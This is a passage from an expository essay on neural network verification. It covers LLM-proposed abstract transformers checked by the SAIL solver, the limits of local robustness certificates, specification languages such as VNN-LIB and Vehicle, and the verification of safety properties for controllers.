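*SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026) uses a language model without having to trust its output. The model proposes an abstract transformer, which is the rule for one operation, and a tool called ProveSound checks it with a logical solver. ProveSound either proves that the rule is sound for every possible input shape or returns a case in which it fails.

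The main example in the SAIL paper is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. No one had published a sound DeepPoly rule for it. For x between −4 and 4, one proposal from the model Llama 4 Maverick used the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the upper and the lower bound. At x = 3 the function is 1 but the line is only 0.875, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. SAIL estimates the size of such errors, gives the model the best failed attempt and a counterexample, and prompts it again. It eventually reached a sound rule with separate upper and lower lines. For these inputs, one such pair is an upper line from (−4, 0) to (3, 1) and a lower line from (−3, 0) to (4, 1).

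If the model never succeeds, SAIL uses a simple rule that is certain to be sound, such as "the output lies between 0 and 1". Gu and colleagues report that they never needed it.

ProveSound's guarantee covers the rule as a mathematical statement about real numbers. It doesn't ensure that the rule is precise, since "the output lies between minus infinity and infinity" would pass. It also doesn't cover rounding or bugs in the compiler that turns the rule into a program. The solver that checks the rule could also have bugs, though many other projects use and test it.

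Murray's work has a similar division of labour. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the theory and its formal proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked every step. Murray reviewed the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, because Rocq cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. The certifier that runs in the experiments is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

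### What a robustness proof leaves out

Even if the arithmetic and the verifier are flawless, a proof of local robustness covers only a small region around one input. Two handwritten digits nearly always differ by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, because their strokes do not line up exactly. So if a verifier proves robustness around 10,000 test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a new user's digit will almost certainly lie outside all of those regions.

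Certified accuracy on the test images is still a useful estimate for new images from the same source. A user can also run the verifier on each new image to check whether the prediction is stable, but a stable wrong prediction gets the same certificate as a stable correct one.

The region may also contain images that should have a different label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, every region includes the same uniformly grey image, so a classifier can be robust around every image only if it always gives the same answer. With smaller limits the conflict is less obvious, but a "counterexample" may still be an ambiguous image whose label people would disagree on.

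Many harms cannot be expressed as a formula. A verifier needs a set of acceptable outputs, and no one can define the set of all medical chatbot answers that are safe for the patient. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small sentence classifier.

### Is specification the main obstacle?

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field needs better languages for stating properties as well as faster algorithms. They describe two separate lines of work, training networks to satisfy a property and verifying that they do. Only verification has a standard formal language, VNN-LIB, so a developer may train for one version of a property and verify another.

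When the older version of VNN-LIB could not express a property, some of the competition's benchmark designers changed the network instead. One benchmark checks whether a network's plan for a power grid obeys physical limits. The formulas for these limits involve sines and cosines, which the language did not support, so the designers built the formulas into the network. Another benchmark is based on a system that looks up records in a database using a tree of small networks, where one network chooses which to run next. The designers replaced the tree with a single larger network, so a proof about the replacement does not apply to the original system.

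There is also a gap between the network's inputs and the quantities people care about. An engineer specifies a distance in feet, but the network usually receives a rescaled number such as 0.6. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) calls this the embedding gap. Their tool lets the engineer write the property once and translates it for training, for the verifier, and for proofs about the rest of the program.

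Better languages can prevent mistakes in translation, but people still have to decide what to specify. Albarghouthi's view that specifying is harder than proving is therefore convincing for image classifiers and chatbots. Computation also remains an obstacle. The property for the vision transformers in the competition was clear, but even the best tool left many instances unsettled.

The best reply comes from control systems, where a narrow property can be worth a great deal. Suppose a vehicle has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and a network looks at its position p and chooses a correction u(p). If a verifier proves that

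|p + u(p)| ≤ 1 for every p between −1 and 1

then a vehicle that starts in the lane never leaves it, however long it drives. A proof about a single step has become a guarantee about all future steps, and it covers every permitted position instead of small regions around test cases.

The competition's cersyve benchmark contains properties of this kind for control tasks with two to six variables. A second network defines a set of safe states, and the verifier must prove that the system stays within its safety limits in those states and never leaves the set. These properties avoid most of the objections to robustness, because the inputs have a physical meaning and leaving the safe set is plainly a failure.

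The guarantee depends on how accurately the physical system is modeled. In the example, it holds only if the real vehicle moves by u(p), even on ice. The competition's drone benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so its proofs apply to that approximation rather than the equations themselves.

The problem of describing images also arises for controllers that use a camera. One benchmark takes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and attaches an image generator to its input. The verifier then works with the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene, so the property is easy to state. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce an image of a wet taxiway at dusk, the controller's behaviour there remains unproved.
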